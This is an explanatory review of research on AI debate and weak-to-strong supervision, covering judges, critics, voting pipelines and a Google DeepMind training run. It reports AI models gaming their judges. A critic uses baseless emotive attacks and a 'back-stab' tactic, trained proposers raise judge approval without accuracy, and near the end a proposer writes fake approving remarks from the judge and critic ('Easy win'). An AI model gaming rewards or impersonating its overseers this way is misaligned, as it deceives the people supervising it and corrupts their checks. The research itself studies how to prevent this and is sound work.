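| Background information | 74.9% | 84.8% |

Debate made the labels slightly worse. The trained model scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower, a difference too small to matter on a test set of about 2,000 answers, but nothing in the table suggests that debate helped.

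The last row shows that the strong model could help the weak one. When Qwen-7B wrote background information about the question without taking a side, the weak model's accuracy rose by 7.3 points and the trained model's by 2.2 points. Combining the labels from 11 such runs raised accuracy to 76.8% for the weak model and 85.1% for the trained model.

In one failed debate, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was hydrogen. Asked directly, Qwen-1.8B correctly said that this was wrong. In the debate, one side argued that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living things, and the other correctly said that organic chemistry studies compounds containing carbon. After reading both arguments, Qwen-1.8B accepted hydrogen.

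Sang and colleagues offer two explanations: the debaters followed instructions poorly and the weak model struggled with long, conflicting texts, or debate suits subjective questions better than questions with definite answers. The first is more convincing, because debate has helped judges on questions with definite answers in several other experiments, and Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge also gained nothing from it. But a judge's weakness alone doesn't make debate useless. In Google DeepMind's later training run, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that extra rounds helped more with a deliberately weakened judge.

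### Teaching the weak model to use a debate

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got better results by training the weak models to read debates. They split each dataset in half and used the true labels of the first half:

1. Two copies of Qwen-14B debate each answer in the dataset over three turns. One makes its case, the other replies and lists flaws, and the first responds.
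2. Qwen-7B, the weak model, trains on the first half, with the debate attached to each question and the true label as the target.
3. The researchers train four such weak models, each on a different set of debates about the same questions.
4. The four models estimate how likely each answer in the second half is to be right, and the average of their estimates becomes its label.
5. A new copy of Qwen-14B, the student, trains on these labels.

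The datasets were SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA (commonsense questions about everyday situations) and AnthropicHH (people's preferences between chatbot replies). The table shows accuracy on test questions.

| Model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no debate | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Student, labels made without debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
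| Student, one weak model with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Student, four weak models sharing the same debates | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 49.7% |
| Student, four weak models with different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Student, true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

The full method beat labels made without debate by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Lang and colleagues emphasize a different measure, the performance gap recovered:

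$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak model}}{\text{student with true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

On SciQ, the PGR rose from 44% to 76%, so the student closed about three quarters of the gap between weak supervision and training on true labels. The measure can be misleading when that gap is small. On AnthropicHH, the PGR doubled from 35% to 70%, but the student trained on true labels was right only 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

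Most of the improvement came from combining several debates. With a single weak model, debate added at most 0.2 points. Sharing one set of debates among four weak models helped only slightly more, so the variety of arguments seems to matter. But the comparison doesn't include four weak models trained without debates, which would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

Lang and colleagues also replaced debate with a one-turn assigned consultancy. The students scored lower on all four datasets than with the full method, but at most 0.4 points lower than with one weak model and debates. Results were similar for market-making, in which a single debater argues for whichever answer the weak model would have rejected, though the largest deficit relative to one weak model and debates was 0.6 points.

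The debates were not very good. In a published example, the question is what people use to lift scrap iron, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. The second debater claims the magnetic field of electromagnets is too weak. The first replies that the argument is flawed because electromagnets do lift magnetic materials, which repeats its position without addressing the strength of the field. Debates longer than three turns made the students less accurate, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the debaters' difficulty with long transcripts.

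Training probably explains why these weak models could use such material when Qwen-1.8B could not. A model trained on the true labels can learn which features of a debate tend to accompany a correct answer, even if the refutations are poor. The weak models were also larger, at half the size of their debaters, while Qwen-1.8B was about a quarter the size of its debaters. To copy the method, a developer would need thousands of questions that have known answers but resemble the questions nobody can check.

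### Copies of a model that discuss a problem and vote

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, use neither true labels nor a judge. Copies of one model solve a problem, read one another's solutions and vote:

1. Three copies solve the problem independently.
2. Each copy reads the other two solutions and writes a new one.
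3. Software extracts the three final answers and finds the most common one, breaking ties at random.
4. Solutions that reach this answer become preferred outputs, and the others become rejected outputs.
5. The model trains on these preferences, with the other copies' solutions included in the prompt.

This method resembles the group discussions in Carro and colleagues' study more than a debate before a judge, although the researchers call it debate. No copy has a side to defend or gains anything by exposing a mistake. The label depends on how many copies reach an answer, so even a decisive objection from one copy affects the label only if it leads another copy to change its answer.

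For the last step, the researchers compared DPO with other training methods. One was KTO, which learns from outputs marked individually as good or bad and doesn't need pairs. The others were imitating only the majority solutions and reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the majority answer.

#### How often the majority was right

Samanta and colleagues checked 2,226 solutions to 742 problems against the true answers. Majority solutions were right 68.0% of the time and minority solutions 28.1%. Training would favour the majority solutions, about a third of which were wrong.

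Training can still help because a majority answer and a minority answer to the same problem can't both be right. If the audit's rates held among the preference pairs, about 68 in every 100 would favour a right answer over a wrong one, 28 would do the reverse, and 4 would contain two wrong answers. The real margin between useful and harmful pairs may be smaller, because answers on which all three copies agree are probably right more often than the rest, and DPO gets no pairs from them. Only 70.5% of the problems gave usable pairs.

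The model also seems to learn more from the rejected solutions than from the preferred ones. During training, the probability of rejected solutions fell sharply, while that of preferred solutions changed little. Since 72% of minority solutions were wrong, the model was mostly learning to avoid errors. Training the model to imitate only the majority solutions helped little in most cases, and it lowered Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.9% to 42.1%.

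Choosing pairs by the model's own confidence would have worked less well. The solutions it ranked most likely were right 51.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for those it ranked least likely.

#### When voting strengthens a shared mistake

Even with an average of 68%, the majority can be wrong nearly every time on some problems. The next table shows how often a majority of three copies would choose the right answer if they voted independently.

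| Invented problem | Each copy is right | The vote favours the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that fail all give the same wrong answer | 60% | 65% |
| Copies that fail all give different wrong answers | 40% | 50% |
| Copies that fail all give the same wrong answer | 40% | 35% |

Voting favours the answer the model gives most often. In the second row, that is the right answer even though most attempts fail, because no single wrong answer comes up as often. In the third row, one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Training on these votes would make that wrong answer even more common, and another round of voting would favour it more strongly.

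Discussion can also lead copies that made different errors to agree on the same one. In one of the researchers' examples, a flight leaves at 8 p.m., passengers should check in two hours early, and the journey to the airport takes an hour, so they have to leave home by 5 p.m. The three copies first answered 7 p.m., 9 p.m. and 5 p.m. After reading the other solutions, the first copy switched to 9 p.m. The third pointed out that the others were adding time to the departure instead of subtracting it, but they outvoted it. DPO would get two pairs from this discussion, both favouring 9 p.m. over the correct answer.

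In another example, the copies had to take 20% off a total of $130. They began with three different answers, then all settled on the correct one, $104. DPO would get no pairs from this discussion, because the final answers were all the same. KTO could still use the three correct solutions.

When three copies of Qwen-2B, the smallest model, discussed GSM8K problems, their final answers all differed 45.6% of the time. In those cases there was no majority, so the preferred answer was chosen at random from the three. All three copies agreed on only 13.4% of problems.

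#### Accuracy after training

The researchers trained four small models on 1,500 problems from each dataset and tested them on 500 others. MATH contains high-school mathematics problems, and MathQA contains multiple-choice problems. The table shows accuracy when one copy of a model answers alone, before and after training with DPO.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 7.7% → 23.5% | 23.0% → 43.9% | 5.0% → 20.9% |
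| Llama-3B | 27.9% → 40.7% | 57.3% → 65.0% | 23.9% → 45.0% |
| Phi-4B | 34.6% → 34.6% | 67.3% → 76.9% | 34.9% → 33.9% |
| Llama-8B | 22.9% → 46.0% | 57.9% → 77.4% | 29.7% → 51.2% |

Discussion followed by a vote also improved. On MATH, Llama-8B went from 32.8% to 59.7%. Repeating the procedure with the trained models usually added another one to three points.

Some of the improvement came from learning to finish within the length limit and format the answer correctly. The main experiments cut off every solution after 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, and counted an answer only if it appeared in a required format. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test not used in training, Qwen-2B's score rose from 3.8% to 63.4%. The researchers estimate that 38 of those roughly 60 points came from better formatting.

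Qwen-2B's improvement on MATH seems to have come only partly from better reasoning, although Samanta and colleagues attribute all of it to that. Their tests that allowed longer solutions, up to 2,048 tokens, are a better measure of what the model learned. In those tests, the untrained model scored 48.2% on MATH and the trained one 54.4%, a gain of about 6 points, compared with 15 under the tight limit. The gain on GSM8K remained large, from 50.8% to 75.5%.

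Majority labels worked about as well as true ones. With DPO, Llama-8B reached 46.4% on MATH from majority labels and 45.1% from true labels. Both kinds of label reward a model for finishing its solutions, which may explain the similar scores even if a third of the majority-preferred answers were wrong. The comparison doesn't show that majority votes are as good as correct labels, also because some runs with true labels went badly. For example, KTO with true labels cut Llama-3B's score on GSM8K from 57.3% to 27.3%, whereas majority labels raised it to 66.3%.

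The discussion appears to have helped. In all eight comparisons, models trained with DPO on votes taken before any discussion improved less than models trained on votes taken afterward. Llama-8B gained 3.7 points on MATH from the earlier votes and 17.1 from the later ones. Training on the later votes also included the other copies' solutions in the prompt, but removing them made little consistent difference to how well a copy answered alone.

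Samanta and colleagues don't report separate results for problems on which the majority had been wrong. Encouragingly, the models became more likely to find a right answer at least once in 20 attempts, by up to 22.4 points on MATH. If training had mostly reinforced shared mistakes, right answers should have become rarer among those attempts. Samanta and colleagues still acknowledge that the method could amplify a model's existing biases and that the model must already be fairly competent.

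The paper's evidence for the second limitation is weak. Qwen-2B solved none of 40 competition problems before or after training, which the paper attributes to a lack of correct answers to reinforce. But those problems were only in the test set, so the model never voted on them in training. With a limit of 512 tokens, it gave two correct answers before training and five after.

### What a debate can teach in theory

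The pipelines show that noisy labels can improve a model, but they don't show how much noise is safe. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this question using a mathematical model in which a proposer answers a series of yes-or-no questions, a critic responds, and a judge gives a verdict after each exchange. The debaters never see the true answers and have to learn from the verdicts alone.

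The results depend on several assumptions. The debaters choose from a finite set of arguments. The judge follows a fixed rule in every verdict, unless the researchers add noise. The debaters know which rules are possible but not which one the judge uses. Under that rule, a proposer with the right answer can win however the critic responds. The guarantees must hold even if the questions come in the worst possible order.

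#### Opponents and partners

In the usual scheme, a critic loses whenever the judge accepts the proposer's answer. Lechner and colleagues show that this is a poor objective for learning. A proposer that always has an unbeatable argument would beat every critic in every round, so all critics are equally good by a worst-case standard, even one that never refutes anything. In one example, there is a one-in-four chance that such a critic lets the proposer repeat a wrong answer forever.

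They propose counting only avoidable losses, which they call regret. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the critic could have refuted it. If the judge rejects a wrong answer, the proposer could have won by giving the right one. Every wrong answer is therefore an avoidable loss for one side, which gives

$$\text{wrong answers} \le \text{proposer's regret} + \text{critic's regret}$$

In the same example, debaters who minimize regret give at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, however long the series lasts.

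Even then, opponents can learn much less than partners. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which opponents who meet the regret standard can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. On all but one question, everyone knows the right answer, but the proposer has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept, so it can't guarantee that it will lose fewer than half of these rounds. On the remaining question, the judge always reveals the truth, so a sensible proposer would learn it after one round. But a proposer that kept guessing at random would still meet the same worst-case standard, because it would lose only half its rounds.

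The theorem therefore shows that this standard allows bad learning, but not that competition always causes it. It also doesn't give developers a simple alternative. The cooperating debaters share the goal of minimizing wrong answers, but nobody in the theorem's setting can reward them for this directly because the true answers are hidden. Developers would have less need for debate if they could already count on AI models to pursue the truth.

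#### A few wrong verdicts

Lechner and colleagues then let the judge give *k* verdicts that break its rule. Suppose that cooperating debaters would need at most *d* wrong answers to learn from a perfect judge. For every *d*, there are cases in which the wrong verdicts force a number of wrong answers proportional to *kd*. A learning strategy that makes some choices at random never gives more than 16*kd* wrong answers on average.

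Ordinary online learning, in which the learner sees a label after each question, is more robust to wrong labels than debate is. In online learning, *k* wrong labels cause about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly, so if 1% of the labels are wrong, the learner's error rate approaches 1%. In debate, the error rate may stay several times higher however long training continues.

A simpler example, in which the right answer is either yes to every question or no to every question, shows how the errors combine. Each question allows four exchanges of arguments, and one of them misleads the judge, but the debaters don't know which. If they choose at random, the verdict is right three quarters of the time, so they soon learn the answer and give fewer than nine wrong answers on average. If the judge is also wrong in a third of the rounds, whatever the debaters write, the verdict is right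 in only three quarters of the remaining two thirds. That is half of all rounds, so the debaters can only guess.

These results describe learners that start with no information about the truth beyond the list of possible rules, but the models in the pipelines had already learned a lot about science and mathematics. Qwen-7B could therefore reach 82.6% on SciQ with labels from a model that was right only 67.6% of the time. Its earlier training would have helped less with questions whose answers that training didn't include.

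## Choosing and training answers that survive a critic

The labels in these pipelines stayed fixed while the student learned from them. But a model that is rewarded based on each new verdict can drift toward answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a critic prevents this, as it is supposed to, by measuring answer accuracy while the models were under pressure to win.

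### Winning over a judge with no critic

Zhou's experiment shows what a critic would have to prevent when a model trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each mathematics problem, and DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer briefly, without extended reasoning.

In one run, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. It accepted about 96% of right answers both times. A right answer's advantage over a wrong one therefore fell from 31 percentage points to 6, so by the end, training rewarded accuracy only weakly.

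Zhou also derives a limit on how far a judge's approval can exceed the truth. If a share *q* of the answers is right, and the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the rates *a<sub>C</sub>* and *a<sub>I</sub>*, then

$$\text{approval rate} - \text{answer accuracy} = (1-q)\,a_I - q\,(1-a_C) \le 1-q$$

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the right answers it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so it can't exceed the share of wrong answers.

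| Model and task | Right before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, brief answers | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, brief answers | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The inequality is true by definition, so the useful finding is how close the models came to the limit. Most of the 73.5-point gap existed before training, when the judge's approval already exceeded accuracy by 51 points. But the limit does explain why this kind of training is most dangerous on hard questions, since a model that is usually wrong has many errors it can learn to present better.

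When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap barely changed. The judge's errors, not DPO itself, therefore caused the inflated approval.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern when using reinforcement learning with fixed judges. Wang trained two small models on grade-school problems in 12 pairings of model and judge. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any pairing, while the judge's approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With one small judge, a model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, and by then the judge accepted almost every answer. With a much stronger judge, the same model's accuracy stayed at 33%.

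Training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards had been limiting it. The same training produced no measurable gain for the smaller model, whose lack of progress may have had other causes.

In one answer that a strong judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A critic could have exposed the error just by pointing to the final sum.

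Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's reduced false acceptance without a critic. The rate was 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the judge was merely told to recompute the answer. This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. On programming problems, the same rule slightly worsened the results of a small judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method therefore fails on questions that are too hard for the judge, where a critic would be most useful.

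### A tree of answers and critiques

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment studied critics in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. This produced more than 52,000 texts per problem and cost about $500 each time. The critic had to argue that the solution was wrong even when it was right. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was then asked whether the solution was correct, and its probability of answering "yes" became the score.

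The researchers used these scores to imitate a contest between a proposer and a critic who both try to win:

1. The judge scores each solution together with each of its critiques.
2. The critic picks the critique that lowers a solution's score the most.
3. The proposer picks the solution that has the highest score after this critique.
4. The researchers check whether that solution is correct.

Suppose a model is asked for the largest prime below 92 and proposes 91, 89 and 87. The correct answer is 89, because 91 is 7 × 13 and 87 is 3 × 29. The table shows invented scores for a small tree with three critiques of each answer.

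| Answer | Judge alone | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average with a critique | Lowest with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 89 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 87 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A proposer that considered only the judge's initial scores would pick 91. But the third critique of 91, that it is divisible by 7, lowers its score to 0.05. No critique of 89 lowers its score much, so 89 has the highest score after its most damaging critique, and a proposer that accounts for critiques picks it.

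In this tree, a critic choosing critiques at random would also be good enough, because 89 has the highest average score. Optimizing the critic matters when good critiques are rare. If only one in ten critiques of 91 mentioned the factor 7 and the others left its score at 0.78, the average would be 0.71, and 91 would win again. But optimizing the critic can also lead the proposer to pick a wrong answer. This would happen if one baseless critique of 89 lowered the judge's score to 0.02, because an optimized critic would choose that critique.

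Rebuttals give the proposer a chance to repair such damage. It might list the divisors that fail for 89 and bring the score back up to 0.60. With *J* as the judge's score for an answer *a*, a critique *c* and a rebuttal *r*, the full contest selects the answer that achieves

$$\max_a \; \min_c \; \max_r \; J(a, c, r)$$

The researchers also varied how hard each player tried to win. They calculated what would happen if a player drew *n* texts at random from its pool, with repeats allowed, and used the best one. In a pool of *N* texts, where the best has rank *N*, the probability of using the text with rank *k* is

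$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *k*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the proposer uses the top solution 18% of the time and one of the top ten 89% of the time. Answer accuracy is the total probability of the correct solutions. When *n* is 1, the player chooses at random, so an unoptimized critic gives each solution its average score.

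### What the critic added

The main experiments covered just 28 problems. Ten were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the rest were Lean proofs from miniF2F and coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Lean is a language that lets software check each step of a proof. The researchers chose problems that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of its attempts, so that better selection could make a difference.

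On LiveCodeBench, selecting harder for the judge's approval alone raised the proposer's score but lowered its accuracy. The same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1, so selecting for a weak judge's approval doesn't always make answers less accurate. Adding an unoptimized critic reduced judge hacking on both LiveCodeBench and Lean, lowering the proposer's scores and raising its accuracy.

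Letting the critic pick the best of ten critiques barely changed accuracy further on any of the three tasks. A round of rebuttals raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, although Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals when neither the rebuttals nor the answers were selected to win. On Lean, rebuttals lowered accuracy and made the judge favour the proposer more. Sonnet may have been better at defending invalid proofs than the judge was at checking the defence.

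A debate also uses more computation than a single solution, which might explain the gains. To test this, the researchers let Sonnet think longer before answering, with a token budget matching the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still gave higher accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but longer thinking worked better on Lean.

#### Why a stronger critic didn't help

One reason is that the unoptimized critic was already quite strong. Each solution's score was an average over 50 critiques, which is much less erratic than a verdict after one critique. A follow-up comment on the study compared two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the scores helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A developer could therefore sample several critiques of each answer and average the judge's scores, since training with only one critique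 per answer would make the reward noisier.

The experiment was also too small to detect minor improvements. Optimizing the critic makes the calculation depend on a few critiques, so the estimates become less certain when the effect should be largest. Arcadia Alignment therefore leaves the question open, and suggests that a stronger critic may help on harder problems or once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary critic.

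Results on individual LiveCodeBench problems support this. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten problems, where the stronger critiques included an input on which the program failed. On another problem, no critique included such an input, and optimizing the critic lowered accuracy.

A published example shows that even a winning critique may be wrong. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, its formula gives 6. A weak critique wrongly agreed with this number and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger critique claimed the correct number was 4, and the judge's score fell to zero.

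The correct number is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour. Each attempt to reach the other then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The critic was right to reject the program, but its calculation was false, and the researchers counted it as a successful counterexample. Selecting critiques that lower the judge's score doesn't distinguish a sound argument from a mistaken one that reaches the right verdict.

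The critics might have done better if they could have reasoned privately. The researchers turned off Sonnet's hidden reasoning to save money, so it often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made selection against the judge alone more accurate on LiveCodeBench, but changed little else there.

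The general pattern also appeared with other debaters and judges, and with 30 more randomly chosen problems. But selection can only pick from what Sonnet already writes, so it can't show whether a model would learn a trick on one problem and then use it on all the others.

### Training the proposer and the critic

Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so a trick can spread during training. Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed and criticized solutions to problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Each training step used eight attempts at each of 64 problems, and no text could exceed 768 tokens.

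They compared four ways of rewarding the proposer:

- **True answers:** the proposer earns a reward for a correct answer.
- **"Consultancy":** the judge sees only the proposer's solution, and its verdict is the reward.
- **Two-turn debate:** a critic attacks the solution before the verdict.
- **Four-turn debate:** the proposer replies to the critic, and the critic then has the last word.

The proposer in this "consultancy" chooses its own answer, so this is not assigned consultancy. It is close to the trained open consultancy that Roger wanted to test.

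The researchers had the debaters argue about a single solution because two debaters often proposed essentially the same one and then either agreed or argued about minor details.

Accuracy on new problems rose under all four methods. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate led to higher final accuracy than consultancy but lower than training on true answers. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as its own judge, the four methods ended with similar accuracy. That judge could already recognize correct solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

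Llama's verdicts became much worse, however. After about 50 steps of four-turn training, Llama increasingly rejected correct solutions. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete or said they fell short of a proof.

In the four-turn version, the critic also learned what the researchers call a "back-stab" strategy. It first said that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in its final speech, after the proposer's only chance to respond.

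They blame two features of the game. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gets no reward for honesty, and the critic always speaks last. Using a stronger judge didn't remove either feature. Qwen3-30B-A3B also began to reject more correct solutions, though more slowly than Llama did.

### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

Training can make a proposer more accurate as long as right answers earn higher rewards than wrong ones, even if the judge rejects most of both. As Arcadia Alignment points out, the verdicts only have to be informative on average. Wells and colleagues' algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, so a critic that lowered every reward by the same amount would not change what the proposer learned.

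The next table shows an invented problem with eight attempts, six of them right. Between the early and late stages of training, the critic learns to make the judge reject almost everything.

| Invented example | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 2% |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 40% |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.155 |
| Right answer, compared with the average | +0.15 | +0.045 |
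| Wrong answer, compared with the average | −0.45 | −0.135 |

Although the judge's accuracy falls below 50%, training still pushes the proposer toward right answers, but only 30% as strongly as before. In about a quarter of such groups, the judge would reject all eight attempts, so the proposer would learn nothing from that problem.

The signal depends on the difference between *a<sub>C</sub>* and *a<sub>I</sub>*. If the critic could make the judge reject every solution, that difference would be zero and the proposer would stop improving. The opposite happened in Zhou's experiment, where the judge came to accept nearly everything.

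The late verdicts would also make poor labels. A developer who filtered answers with them would discard four out of five correct answers, although 97% of the few answers kept would be correct.

Wells and colleagues suggest that a dishonest critic might be acceptable if developers use only the proposer's answers. But Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained in both roles, and we can't tell from the accuracy of its solutions whether learning to make baseless accusations affected its honesty elsewhere.

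### Stopping baseless critiques

Debate's advantage over consultancy is a preliminary result. The published comparison comes from one random seed. Other runs looked similar, but Wells and colleagues had not yet done a larger analysis. They were also hoping for a positive result and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, so some of debate's lead could come from better instructions. The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth, and the researchers hadn't tested debate without it.

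Another missing comparison is a proposer trained against a critic that doesn't learn. Such a critic couldn't discover that harsh language sways the judge, and Arcadia Alignment's results suggest it might help as much as one that learns. If so, a developer could get the benefit of criticism without training a model to win by attacking correct work. However, the proposer could gradually learn which mistakes a fixed critic misses.

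Wells and colleagues propose two changes to the game. The first penalizes the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is baseless. For this to work, someone must be able to tell which critiques are baseless, and a judge swayed by emotive language might also accept a proposer's dismissal of a sound objection. The second has both sides write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer wait until the proposer had finished, but it would still gain only from rejections.

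Letting the critic agree with the proposer could change that incentive, provided the critic was rewarded for endorsing a correct solution. If it were merely told to be honest, it would still be rewarded for a successful attack.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate reduced reward hacking in Google DeepMind's training run. They attribute the different result partly to using harder problems and not artificially shortening the reasoning. They also found that an unrestricted critic came to dominate the judge, so they limited the length of its critiques. Wells and colleagues don't yet know whether changing the rules can make the game robust, or whether the critic will just learn a subtler trick after each fix.

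## Google DeepMind's 2026 training run with a critic

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a critic could keep a judge reliable through a long training run. Like Wells and colleagues, they trained one model to both propose and criticize solutions to mathematics problems, but Wells and colleagues had seen their judge get much worse. One important difference is that Google DeepMind limited its critic to 150 words.

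The model in training was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems came from a private collection resembling the AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students. The researchers trained on half of the problems and measured progress on the other half. The judge solved 66.7% of these on its own. The model in training started slightly below that score but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

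### How votes became rewards

In each debate, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic wrote one short critique, each after reasoning privately. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging the votes made the reward less erratic than a single verdict would have. Depending on the run, the critic could write up to 50, 100 or 150 words (not counting its private reasoning), and it lost reward in proportion to any excess.

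About half of each training batch taught the model to propose solutions, and the rest taught it to criticize them. To train the critic, the software generated one solution, sampled several critiques of it, and obtained a verdict on each. Training then made the model more likely to produce the critiques that won more votes.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compared this with two other methods. Judge-only training had no critic and rewarded the proposer by the share of votes that accepted its solution. Wells and colleagues had called the same kind of training "consultancy". The other method rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer, which shows roughly how well a perfect judge would have done. The debate and judge-only runs used the true answers only to measure progress.

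### Measuring how much the verdicts reveal

To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. Like macro-F1, it accounts for how the judge treats both right and wrong answers.

The next table shows why this matters, using an invented set of 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

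| Invented example | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Average reward | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Judge accuracy | 88% | 81% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The judge now accepts nearly every answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy falls by only seven points because it accepts nearly all the right answers, but the coefficient falls by two thirds. The coefficient would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject almost everything, so it can be used to detect hacking by either side.

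### Accuracy with and without a critic

| Source of the reward | Peak answer accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic raised peak accuracy by about two points. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues express this as a share of the distance between training with the judge alone and training on true answers:

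$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

This share is uncertain because the researchers had only one run with true answers, although they combined three judge-only runs and four runs with a critic. If the run with true answers had peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised the peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

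The researchers give more weight to what happened after accuracy peaked. In judge-only training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer who could measure accuracy would stop judge-only training at the right moment and lose only two points, but on tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when that is.

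However, the comparison over time has a weakness. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two roles, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning should also delay reward hacking, and they don't report a judge-only run at the lower learning rate.

There is some evidence that the runs with a critic had settled and were not just progressing slowly. The researchers matched proposers against critics saved slightly earlier or later in training. Later proposers won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved until about 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently.

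### How the proposer fooled the judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the missing critic and approved its own work. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the 60% mark. The proposer also wrote with unwarranted authority, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

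In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, in order, at various times during the day. The secretary always types the top letter. By lunchtime, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters might or might not remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. It assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first. But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, but the proposer counted only one. The correct total is 704. The proposer followed its solution with imagined remarks from the critic and the judge, including "Easy win." The judge accepted 128, even though its own explanation put letter 9 last.

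The proposer's instructions mentioned a judge and an opponent named Bob, which may have encouraged it to impersonate them. But deleting the impersonations would not solve the problem, because in Wang's experiments with grade-school mathematics, the answers that exploited the judges were ordinary wrong solutions.

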